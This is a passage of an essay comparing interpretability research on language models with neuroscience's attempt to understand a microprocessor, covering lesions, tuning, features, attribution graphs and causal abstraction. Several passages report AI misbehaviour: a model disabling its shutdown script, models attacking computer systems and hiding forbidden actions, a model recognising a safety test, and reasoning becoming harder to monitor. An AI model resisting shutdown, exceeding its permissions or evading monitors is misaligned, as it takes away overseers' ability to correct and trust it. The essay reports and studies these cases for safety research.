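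Suppose, with invented numbers, that one transistor switches 20 times per hundred steps in a dark stage of the game and 60 times in a bright one. The experimenter edits the game's colours to make the dark stage bright, without changing the order of the instructions. If the transistor still switches about 20 times, its switching depends on the stage of the game, not its brightness. If it switches 60 times, its switching depends on brightness, and the experimenter can then interfere with the transistor to see whether the picture changes.

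Suppose that disabling a transistor ruins the picture. The transistor is causally relevant, but the result is consistent with several accounts of what it does. Hu and colleagues say the researcher should state the proposed operation and work out what else would follow from it. Here, a few short test programs would be enough to distinguish three accounts.

| What the transistor does | A program that draws a pixel | A program that only adds | A program that only copies a number |
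|---|---|---|---|
| Carries the brightness value to the screen | Fails | Works | Works |
| Forms part of the adder, which the drawing program uses | Fails | Fails | Works |
| Passes on the clock signal | Fails | Fails | Fails |

An experimenter who only ran the drawing program would see the same failure in every row.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the step from roles to organisation with an example from mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, the activity of neurons on both sides of a region at the front of its brain predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, they disturbed this activity, but it recovered quickly once the silencing stopped. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait. So either side, if undisturbed, can preserve the plan and restore it in the other. Someone who had silenced only one side might have concluded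 that it hardly mattered, as with the cash register that had two carry mechanisms.

The last rule might have helped most with the chip. If somebody rewrote Space Invaders for a different processor, the game would go through much the same steps without any of the original transistors. That would suggest looking to the game's instructions to explain it. Hu and colleagues similarly report that the algorithm a circuit in a language model carries out can stay fairly constant across training and model size, even as the components implementing it change.

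These rules would have stopped anyone from taking the "Donkey Kong transistor" seriously, but they would have been less help in finding the right answer. The rows of the table above came from knowing that processors contain adders and clocks. A researcher who had never heard of an adder could not have proposed that a transistor was part of one. Jonas and Kording complained of this lack of theory. Hu and colleagues tell researchers to state a hypothesis about a part's role, but researchers need some idea of what roles are possible before they can form one.

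He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) suggest starting at Marr's top level, which concerns what a system computes and why. They write that few people study this, while most interpretability research deals with implementation and some with algorithms. They point out that biologists have mapped every neuron and connection in a tiny worm, but the map was not enough to explain its behaviour. In their main example, deception, researchers would first define what counts as lying for an AI system and ask what purpose it serves. At the middle level, they would ask how the model represents the truth and an intention to deceive, and how it combines them. They would need to know which layers or attention heads are involved only after that, though He and colleagues allow that findings at the bottom level can also narrow the search higher up.

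The chip shows why the top level matters and why it is hard to describe correctly. The 6502 carries out whatever instructions it receives, so it is wrong to say that its function is to play Donkey Kong. It is easy to make the same mistake with a language model. "It predicts the next word" describes what people trained the model to do, but may be a poor description of what any part of it computes.

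### An argument over the inheritance from neuroscience

Hu, He and their colleagues want interpretability to learn more from neuroscience. Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) argued that the field had already inherited its basic ideas from neuroscience and connectionism, the study of thought as the work of networks of simple units. Sharkey thought this was unfortunate because computational neuroscience had not made a huge amount of progress, and attributed the slow progress to the difficulty of working on brains.

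In the comments on Sharkey's post, Adam Shai disagreed about the cause, suspecting that the framework was wrong as well. Shai pointed out that researchers had now had a few years with intelligent systems that were easy to experiment on, and could see how far the inherited approach had got them. Shai called this weak evidence, which seems right, since a few years is not long. But it has the same structure as the chip experiment, because once the practical obstacles are gone, we can no longer blame them for the lack of an explanation.

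Sharkey accepted that the framework might be wrong, but thought current ideas were closer to the right one than Shai believed. Sharkey added that we can't infer from neuroscience's slow progress how far from current ideas we should look for a better framework.

Another commenter, who had a background in neuroscience, doubted that interpretability had inherited much from that field. Nearly every science turns things up or down to see what happens, the commenter argued, so ablation need not have come from brain research. This is a fair point about history, but it doesn't help interpretability much, because lesioning the chip gave misleading results for reasons unrelated to the method's origin.

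A third commenter complained that interpretability researchers ignored older work on explaining AI systems, even though their own methods kept failing in the same ways. The commenter suggested that Jonas and Kording's microprocessor paper might be relevant for anyone who preferred to read neuroscience, but did not apply its results to any particular method.

Sharkey's own hope was to take apart the weights instead of the activity. *Parameter decomposition* splits a network's weights, W, into simpler components that add up exactly to the original:

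W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ.

Each component is supposed to correspond to one mechanism. Sharkey argued that because the sum is exact, no mechanism can be left out. A commenter replied that a researcher might explain several components and still have a big one that made no sense. This objection seems correct, because whatever components we start with, we can make the sum exact by adding one more that contains everything left over. The method's value therefore depends on whether the components are simple. Sharkey presented the method as an early idea.

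### How much understanding is enough?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for something like a full explanation, the goal assumed by everyone discussed so far. They were disappointed with the progress that they and others had made towards complete reverse engineering. Sparse autoencoders still reproduced a model's activity with significant errors. Networks compensated for damage, which spoiled the results of lesion experiments. Models also now work through long chains of reasoning and use outside tools, which gives researchers something much more complicated to explain.

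They claim that partial understanding has been enough for useful work, not that complete understanding is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it. In their favourite example, Anthropic's researchers subtracted a single direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activity, which partly repaired a safety test that the model had learned to recognise.

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which they judged by how accurately they could reconstruct a model's activity from a limited number of features. In hindsight, they could not say how much a smaller error mattered. They learned more by testing the method on specific tasks. For example, they had expected a classifier built on these features to work better on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. They now want to test every project on a *proxy task*, which can be measured on today's models and stands in for what they will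 need from future ones.

A proxy task can test understanding as well as usefulness. In one that Nanda and colleagues recommend, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to find it without being told what it is. This is Lazebnik's advice to practise on a problem with a known solution. But Nanda and colleagues also warn that researchers can succeed at a task and miss its purpose. A lie detector that only catches cases where a model openly says it should lie may score very well and still miss strategic deception. The objection from He and colleagues would be that its makers had skipped the question of what deception is.

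Nanda and colleagues also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it involves no interpretability. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and told it that it would be shut down before it had finished them. Sometimes the model disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

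With this answer, the team in effect concedes much to Jonas and Kording. If the methods don't lead to an account like the one engineering students learn, the team will do without it and judge the methods by what they accomplish, which is closer to Lazebnik's standard of repair. But a conflict between two instructions is much like a burnt part, since there was one fault and it was visible in the model's reasoning. It is an easier case than Lazebnik's mistuned radio.

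Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the full ambition a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares pragmatic methods to fixing software by switching settings on and off until the software works. The fix may work for a while, but nobody knows when it will stop working. Future AI systems will probably be very different from current ones, so Gao wants to know why a safety method works. That knowledge would give some warning before the method failed.

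Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious research. One test is to write an explanation of when a feature is active, use it to simulate the feature's activity, and replace the real values in the model with the simulated ones. If the model performs as well as before, the explanation has captured what matters. This test applies Jonas and Kording's replacement standard to an explanation. But every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao can think of, so researchers have to use weaker tests and make them stricter as the methods improve.

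As evidence of progress, Gao compares an older circuit with newer ones. In 2022 researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or at least 1,536 channels in total, and the circuit still left out a large part of the network. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons, but it did this by training new models designed to have simple circuits. Gao admits that this makes the comparison harder, and only guesses that the technique will extend to existing models, which are the closer equivalent of Lazebnik's radio.

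The most serious objection came from a commenter on Gao's post, who argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large AI system in their head. Gao might settle for being able to answer any one question about the system, given enough time. But being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it, which again means understanding the whole network. And if a well-supported but uncertain answer is good enough, the commenter couldn't see how the ambitious approach still differed from the pragmatic one.

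Another commenter described what still seems to be a difference. If developers use a signal from inside a model to decide how to train it, training favors changes that hide whatever produces the signal. A researcher who understands the mechanism has a better chance of noticing this and correcting the cause. This is a reason to understand more than the immediate task requires, though not necessarily everything.

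Commenters on the pragmatic proposal had a similar argument. One doubted that important discoveries come from planning for usefulness, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be good for before they had them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. Both claims can be true. Lazebnik would probably have sided with the first commenter, since he thought biologists had plenty of useful small results but lacked the one thing they needed to put them together.

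*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both Nanda and Gao, proposes leaving the understanding to another AI system. Researchers would train an assistant on a task such as predicting what a model will do from its internal activity. In one version, the first half of the assistant compresses that activity into a short list of concepts, and the second half receives only that list when it answers people's questions. Lazebnik had said that people need formal tools because they can keep track of so few variables, and the assistant could keep track of far more. But it is also a trained network whose workings nobody designed. Even if it correctly predicted the effect of every lesion, we might still lack an explanation that a person can follow.

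Anthropic, where much of the ambitious research took place, has since moved toward pragmatic work. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. Over the past year it has turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking" at the time.

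Another of Lindsey's reasons is that the simplest methods are becoming less reliable. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain why it resisted shutdown, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers will therefore have to look inside models more often, even if they only want a warning that something is wrong. Lindsey also describes new research on how models think at several levels of abstraction, which is roughly what He and colleagues had asked for.

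## Whether a microprocessor is a fair stand-in for a trained network

The neuroscientist who thought a chatbot might be the easiest of the three systems to understand gave no evidence that a large language model (LLM) is more like a brain than a chip is. Luigi Petrucco, who also trained as a neuroscientist, offers a reason to think it is in the essay *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?* The essay is undated, but Petrucco probably wrote it in 2025, since he treats that year's circuit-tracing research as the latest news and marks one footnote as a 2026 update.

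### Layers that hide their contents

Engineers build a computer in layers. Some decide how to represent things as binary numbers, some write algorithms for arithmetic on those numbers, some design hardware to carry the voltages, and others write the games. Each group can ignore what goes on inside the other layers as long as the connections between the layers stay the same. Petrucco calls this "abstraction segregation".

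In Space Invaders, a microprocessor might use the same adder to update the score, move an alien and count down a timer within a fraction of a second. If the adder outputs 12, that could be a score, a position or a time, depending on the program. So there is no reason to expect a transistor's activity to track anything on the screen, and it makes little sense to correlate the two, even if it makes sense to correlate a neuron's activity with what an animal sees.

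Nobody can redesign an animal's vision from scratch and plug it back in. Its neurons have to change gradually while the animal is alive, and Petrucco thinks this ties their activity more closely to the outside world. Researchers have found human neurons that respond to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston, predicted where an animal will go next from its brain activity, and erased particular memories. People interpret these successes differently. Jonas and Kording also cite the Aniston study, as an example of how much responses vary within a brain area.

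Training changes a neural network gradually as well, adjusting all its weights to reduce its error. If detecting fur helps a network to classify photographs, training will push some of its weights towards detecting fur. Nobody adjusted the 6502's transistors to correct errors in Space Invaders. Petrucco presents this explanation as a guess and asks whether anyone has made the argument more rigorously.

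Andrew Lampinen, a cognitive psychologist at Google DeepMind, told The Transmitter that once a network's architecture is good enough, its data and training affect its representations much more than the architecture does. This offers some support for the idea that training fits a network's activity to the world.

The objection looks stronger still because language models also run on chips. The transistors in those chips presumably track the meaning of a text no better than the 6502's tracked the screen, but interpretability researchers record the numbers the chips calculate. Those numbers are more like the contents of the game console's memory. If Jonas and Kording had recorded that memory, they would probably have found some bytes that followed a character's position on the screen. Some of their trouble with tuning came from recording transistors instead of memory.

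However, a trained network can also contain general-purpose parts. Petrucco describes a mechanism called induction. If word A came before word B earlier in a text, the model becomes more likely to predict B when A appears again, even if it never saw either word in training. A component that copies the next word, whatever it is, resembles a register more than a Jennifer Aniston neuron. A researcher who tested it only on stories that kept repeating one character's name might conclude that it was tuned to that name.

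Jonas and Kording wrote in 2017 that researchers had made progress in understanding image classifiers, but that more complex networks were still completely opaque. They took this as a bad sign for neuroscience, because the brain might learn through gradual adjustments like those that train a network. Researchers have since learned a good deal about language models, so "completely" is out of date.

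Petrucco concedes in a footnote that people understand microprocessors much better than language models. He claims only that someone who knew nothing about either system would learn more about the language model just by watching it run. Petrucco expects this person to find internal variables that track the world, and sometimes to steer the model with them, but not to give a thorough account of how it produces an answer. Jonas and Kording were asking for that account, so the network would still fail their test even if Petrucco is right about how it differs from a chip.

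### Circuits that nobody designed

Layers also make a chip easier to explain. Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, points out that a designer working without them would have to keep track of the physics of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Designers therefore break a system into parts they can understand separately, restrict how those parts can affect one another, and repeat this at higher levels. Thompson wanted to see what would happen if a circuit were made without these steps.

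The experiment used a 10 by 10 corner of a reconfigurable chip. Each of the 100 cells could perform a simple logical operation and exchange signals with its neighbours, and 1,800 bits determined the whole arrangement. A computer started with 50 random arrangements, scored how well each distinguished a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and bred new arrangements mostly from the better ones, with random changes. The task was hard because the circuit had no clock or timing components, and one cycle of the slower tone lasts at least 200,000 times as long as a signal takes to pass through a cell. After two or three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit appeared to work perfectly.

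Thompson then lesioned the circuit more thoroughly than Jonas and Kording lesioned their chip. A program picked a cell at random, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and left it that way if the circuit still worked. It repeated this until it had found the largest set of cells that it could fix together, which left only 32 cells that mattered.

Some cells in Thompson's circuit had no connection through which they could affect the output. Yet holding one of them constant badly damaged the circuit's performance, although no other cell used its result. Thompson suspected that such cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetically. Other cells had effects too small for his test program to detect when it held them constant one at a time, but holding them all constant caused noticeable damage. When Thompson moved the circuit to a different part of the same chip, its score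 dropped by about 7%.

The lesions correctly identified the working parts, including some that a wiring diagram would have ruled out, but did not show how the circuit distinguished the tones. Bird and Layzell later described the circuit's timing mechanism as a subtle physical property of the chip, "possibly" stray capacitance.

Their own evolved oscillators were just as awkward. When the experimenters reloaded one that had needed the soldering iron, it worked with the iron on or off, but it failed if they set its switches in a different order. The circuit seems to have depended on something left over from loading, such as an electric charge.

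Some circuits turned into radios because of the scoring rule. Steady oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so the experimenters also gave points for a strong output, even if it was only noise. These circuits amplified radio signals that were steady enough to score well during each test, which lasted two-thousandths of a second.

This is a problem for Petrucco's argument. Selection did tie these circuits to the outside world, but to a part of it that nobody had considered. Training can likewise lead a network to track anything that reduces its error. A unit may correspond closely to some property of the data that researchers haven't thought of, and so can't plot a tuning curve for.

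Schultz concludes from the evolved radio that biological circuits really are special. Engineers' circuits have tidy modules, whereas the parts of a cell interact in ways that are hard to predict, and their function is not always well defined. But he treats the oscillators and the radios as the same circuits. Bird and Layzell explained only the radios, so their result is more discouraging than Schultz's version, in which the engineers solve the mystery by recognising a radio.

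A neural network avoids some of these difficulties. Its parts affect one another only through the calculations in its program, so a soldering iron can't become part of the mechanism. Researchers can also copy the network exactly. But training doesn't restrict the interactions between parts the way a designer would.

Bird and Layzell thought that constraining evolution would make its circuits easier to understand but would sacrifice whatever advantages the strange designs had. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by Gao's team, reports a similar trade-off in language models, where forcing most weights to zero made the circuits easier to read but the models less capable. Someone who repeated the main experiments argues in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* that even these readable circuits can misrepresent what the model does.

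### Whether strongly tuned units matter

If training ties a network's activity to the world, networks should contain units that are tuned to recognisable things, and they do. But a tuned unit may not be an important one. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit in several image networks preferred one class of image:

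selectivity = (a − b)/(a + b),

where a is the unit's average activity for its favourite class and b is its average for all the others. For example, a unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

They then disabled the units one at a time. In a small network that read handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from losing it was only 0.095. In networks that classified small photographs, it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In a larger network trained on ImageNet photographs, selective units mattered no more than the others.

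*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) objected that overall performance can hide serious damage. Suppose a network sorts photographs into 1,000 equally common classes, and losing one unit reduces its accuracy on one class from 80% to 30%. Its overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points. The researchers found that losing a single unit often greatly reduced accuracy on a few classes, and that the unit's selectivity predicted this reasonably well.

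That is a good reply, although the class that suffered was not always the one the unit preferred, as Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out. They also saw a limitation in all these experiments. Disabling a unit tests what happens to a network that has learned to work with it, but not whether the network needed to learn a unit like that in the first place. So they changed the training, making each network minimise

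classification error − α × average selectivity.

A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. In one type of network, Leavitt and Morcos reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing any accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while losing around 2%. In another, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by more than 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network less accurate. They also checked whether the selectivity had simply moved into combinations of units, and found that it mostly had not.

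Ordinary training therefore produces tuned units that a network could have worked without. They may still have a function in the networks that contain them, as a gearbox does in a petrol car even though most electric cars don't change gear.

The type of tuning may matter too. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which disabling units tuned to the angle of an edge did more harm than disabling less tuned ones. An image network probably needs to detect edges early on, but it doesn't need to identify a class such as "cat" until its last few layers. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) makes a stronger criticism, suggesting that tuning to classes may mislead anyone who wants to understand a network.

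In *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, Lindsay (2022) treats these results as a warning to neuroscientists. Lindsay thinks artificial networks are a better test bed than a microprocessor because they have more in common with brains.

### Whether features do better than units

Researchers hoped that features would make better parts than single units, but the evidence from 2026 is mixed.

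*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.9 million features from six language models. The paper concentrated on features that respond to only one token (a word or piece of a word), because it is clear what such a feature should affect. Disabling one lowered the model's score for its token in 178 of the 208 conditions tested. This is a better result than Morcos and colleagues got for units, but the test was also easier, because it measured the effect on the feature's own token instead of on the model's overall performance.

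The results also depended on which family of sparse autoencoders had produced the features. With LlamaScope features, the token recovered to within twice its original rank 96–98% of the time, so a token that had been the model's tenth choice would end up twentieth or better. Something else in the model must have compensated for most of the loss. Features from the other two families were harder to replace. An investigator's conclusion about whether features are necessary could therefore depend on the tool used to find them. Jonas and Kording didn't have this problem, because everyone agrees on what counts as a transistor.

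*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) compared ten features that respond to people's names. The most selective ones, for Sid, Eve and Adam, had little effect when the researchers disabled them. The features for Jane, Tom and Mary were less selective but had larger effects. The correlation between selectivity and effect was −0.56, which resembles the old result for units. But with only ten features, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would turn up about 9% of the time even if there were no real relationship.

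In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) returned to studying individual neurons. They found that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a language model made a verb agree with its subject. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city, small groups of neurons represented the state, and changing their activity changed the answer.

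Arora and colleagues searched for neurons by estimating their effect on the model's output, whereas Morcos and colleagues had started from tuning. This difference may matter more than whether researchers study units or features. A single unit chosen for what it does can be a more useful part than a feature chosen because it responds to something recognisable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that researchers may still mistake a successful probe for evidence of control.

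### Which of the chip's failures depend on its design

The tuning curves failed partly because the chip wasn't designed for its transistors to track the picture, whereas training often favors units that track a network's input. But the misleading curves arose because bright stages of the game coincided with particular instructions, and this kind of coincidence can happen in any system. A tuned unit in a network is more likely than a tuned transistor to reflect something the system uses, but the curve alone doesn't show what that something is.

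The lesions would have been misleading even if nobody had designed the chip. They appeared to reveal a "Donkey Kong transistor" because the games shared parts and the experimenters tested only three games. A trained network can also share parts between tasks. Unlike the 6502, it might contain a part specialised for one task, so a lesion has a better chance of finding such a part. But the results would look much the same whether the part was specialised or shared. Lesions may even be harder to interpret in a network, because language models compensate for damage, which the chip did not do.

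The misleading rhythms matter least for trained networks. They came from averaging the activity of a chip that runs to a clock and repeats its instructions. A language model computes its layers in a fixed order for each token, and researchers can record every unit separately, so they have little need for regional averages.

Dimensionality reduction found the 6502's clock because the method minimizes total squared error, which favours signals that many parts share. Suppose the clock affects 1,000 transistors and a carry signal affects 8, all by the same amount. Leaving out the clock adds 125 times as much error as leaving out the carry, even though the carry is more useful for understanding how the chip adds. The clock was an engineer's choice, and Thompson's circuit had none, but this bias towards shared signals doesn't depend on design. A sparse autoencoder is also trained for accurate reconstruction,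 so it could miss a faint signal with large consequences in the same way, although a dictionary of thousands of features leaves much more room for such a signal than six dimensions do.

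## Whether a trained network can have an engineer's diagram

Even if a network's parts are easier to interpret than a chip's transistors, someone still has to describe how they work together. An engineer's diagram does this for a radio on one page. Nobody has drawn a comparable diagram for a large neural network, and Kording has argued that it may be impossible.

### Three rules for tic-tac-toe

He made the argument with the AI researcher Timothy Lillicrap two years after the microprocessor study, in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019), which compares tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe can be played out in 255,168 ways, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a short list of rules for playing Go well, although people have long tried to write one. Lillicrap and Kording think that the rules of good Go have a "heavy tail",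 meaning that the less important rules together still matter a great deal. For example, suppose that Go takes a million rules, and that the second is half as important as the first, the third a third as important, and so on. Someone who learned the first thousand would have learned only about 52% of what matters.

Lillicrap and Kording next point out that adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them, and that a famous song is about red ones. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows about balloons has to store them. They add that engineers have struggled to compress photo classifiers below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people can't understand the compressed networks either.

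By contrast, fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Researchers understand that code and teach it to students. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that, for now, the training procedure is the part of a network we understand best, and that neuroscientists should study how the brain learns.

The comparison with Go proves less than it seems to. A program that plays perfect Go would fit on a page, because it only has to try every possible continuation and choose the best. It would never finish, though, so Go has a short description but not one that anyone could use in a reasonable time. Some Go networks have also learned entirely by playing against themselves. The code, the rules and some random numbers completely determine what these networks learn, so the complexity of the outside world can't be what makes them hard to explain.

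The argument about balloons is better, but it applies mainly to facts. A supermarket's cash register may store 30,000 prices that no formula can shorten, and a repairer can ignore them all while fixing the part that adds. An engineer's diagram of the 6502 chip also leaves out the games the chip can run, such as Donkey Kong. But a network, unlike a cash register, stores facts and procedures in the same weights, so researchers have to find out by experiment how far they can separate the two.

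The training code specifies how to make a network, but the same code can produce networks with quite different weights, depending on their random starting values. Someone who has only the code therefore can't tell what is wrong with a particular network, much as someone who has only a factory's assembly instructions can't tell which capacitor in a radio has drifted.

A single behaviour may also have a short description when the whole network has none. Researchers had found the algorithm of the small network that learned modular addition, but had treated its layer of neurons as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that layer as approximating an integral, and supports the explanation with a formal proof. That network does only one thing, whereas a language model does so many that a manual with a page for each would be enormous. A repairer who needed only one page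 could ignore the rest, provided that the other pages didn't change what it meant.

Lillicrap and Kording allow that someone may yet invent an "intermediate language" for trained networks. They suggest a good test of such a language, which is whether people could use it to write a network that recognises images or plays Go, without training one. Olah's colleagues passed a small version of this test by rewriting one piece of an image network by hand, but nobody has done this for a large network.

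Lazebnik's requirements are easier to meet in part. He wanted a standard notation that included quantities and showed reusable modules.

### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs look the most like circuit diagrams. To get the parts, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) trains a *transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer of neurons from its input, using a few features at a time, so it can replace that step of the computation. In this version, each feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and of every later one. The largest transcoder for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, about 235 of which were active on an average token.

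The substitute is far from perfect. In a smaller research model, it chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts, which left out the easiest ones. So when the researchers draw a graph for one prompt, they add error terms that make up the difference. They also freeze the model's attention, meaning that they copy from the original which earlier words the model drew information from. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, and the input to each feature is a simple sum:

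input = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + errors,

where each a is the activity of an earlier feature or token and each w is the strength of its connection. Every product becomes an arrow. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" receives 5 × 0.6 = 3 from a "Texas" feature, 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "say a capital" feature, and 1 from errors. The graph then accounts for five-sixths of its input.

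Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a path like this when Claude 3.5 Haiku named the capital of the state containing Dallas. One route ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and another ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas features in the real model and switched on features for California, it answered "Sacramento".

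Error terms have no incoming connections, so a researcher who traces a path back to one can trace it no further. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious software with strange spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. According to *What Is the Functional Role of SAE Errors?*, error terms often carry a non-trivial share of the influence, especially on complex or unusual prompts.

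Freezing attention leaves another gap in explaining induction, the copying mechanism that Petrucco described. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later says "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for those prompts, they say they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

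The graphs are quantitative, but their numbers apply to only one prompt. They are like a diagram that gives the current in every wire at one moment, but a repairer needs the value of each component. Ameisen and colleagues also looked at the permanent connections between features and found most of them hard to read because of the interference that Turner and colleagues later studied. Ameisen and colleagues had more success when they considered only the features active in addition problems.

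Graphs work less well as a standard language. Anyone can now draw them for popular models with public weights, using the software Anthropic released in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). But each newly trained transcoder has its own features, which researchers must name and group by hand. An engineer can use one symbol for any resistor, but when Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with "during", they could not find a single feature that was active on all twelve. Larger transcoders tended to split concepts more finely.

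The best evidence is for modules. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the total along one path and works out its last digit along another. The second path uses a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Lindsey and colleagues found the same feature active in a table of astronomical measurements and in a list of academic references, where the model had to give the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It apparently added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and got 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, the answer became 1998, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

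An engineer would call that a reusable part, and nobody who had studied the model only on addition problems would have guessed how widely the model reuses it. Researchers could also separate this procedure from the facts around it, such as when *Polymer* was founded. Still, as Lillicrap and Kording would have expected, Lindsey and colleagues concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could faithfully describe what the model does, even in fairly simple cases.

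Some later researchers have stopped trying to read the graphs. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via its Computational Graph* trains a classifier to recognise faulty reasoning steps from the shape of their attribution graphs, and reports that the shape is highly predictive. *CodeCircuit* (2026) looks for similar signs that a model has written correct computer code. In both studies, intervening on the graphs' features changed the model's behaviour, so the graphs capture some of what causes that behaviour. But a classifier can use the graphs even if nobody can read them, much as Brown's neuroscientists could diagnose a broken disk controller without knowing how a computer works.

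### A grammar without a diagram

Researchers can also begin with a diagram and ask whether the network matches it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes *causal abstraction* as a framework for explaining a complex system by a simpler causal model that is consistent with the system's detailed causal structure. The simpler model can be any algorithm. It is an abstraction of the network if there is a way to translate the network's states into the algorithm's such that, for every intervention covered by the translation,

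translation of (the network after the intervention) = the algorithm after (the translated intervention).

Changing the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as making the corresponding change to the algorithm.

The usual test is the *interchange intervention*, a form of activation patching in which the hypothesized algorithm predicts the exact result. For example, a researcher might think that a network adds three numbers by adding the first two, storing the subtotal in a certain group of units, and then adding the third. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces the activity of those units with their activity from a run on 4, 5 and 9. If the hypothesis is right, the units now hold 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. If they actually hold the sum of the last two numbers, it will output 1 + 14 = 15. Ordinary patching would show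 only that the units affect the output. The researcher can repeat the test on many pairs of inputs to measure how often the algorithm's prediction is correct.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) use this framework in *Causal Abstraction* to restate most of the field's methods, including activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders. This makes the framework the strongest candidate for a standard language. The framework is also as quantitative as the algorithm someone proposes, and an algorithm can have modules.

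However, causal abstraction only provides a language for writing the diagram. Researchers still have to work out the diagram itself, as Lazebnik did when he lost the plan of his radio. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* also notes that for large networks, researchers in practice aim for an approximate match. They then have to decide how close the match must be and how complicated the translation may be, because a flexible enough translation can match an algorithm even to a random network.

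### Networks trained to be readable

Engineers can read radios partly because other engineers designed them to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao's team imposed a similar limit on small language models. They trained the models on Python code and, at every training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

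The models then did 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, the team froze parts of the model at their average activity to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task well. These circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that was equally good at predicting text.

In Python, a piece of text must close with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. One neuron in the model detects an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The complete diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An engineer would recognise it as a circuit diagram in which the weights are the quantities.

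The diagram of another circuit let Gao's team predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. It judges the depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so the average falls as the text gets longer. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100. The team predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. Lazebnik wanted a language that would let someone calculate what a system will do before trying it, and Gao's team found this fault that way.

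A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. The team had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and does not expect sparse models ever to match the best ordinary ones. The researchers explained three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. For harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other work. The researchers concede that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

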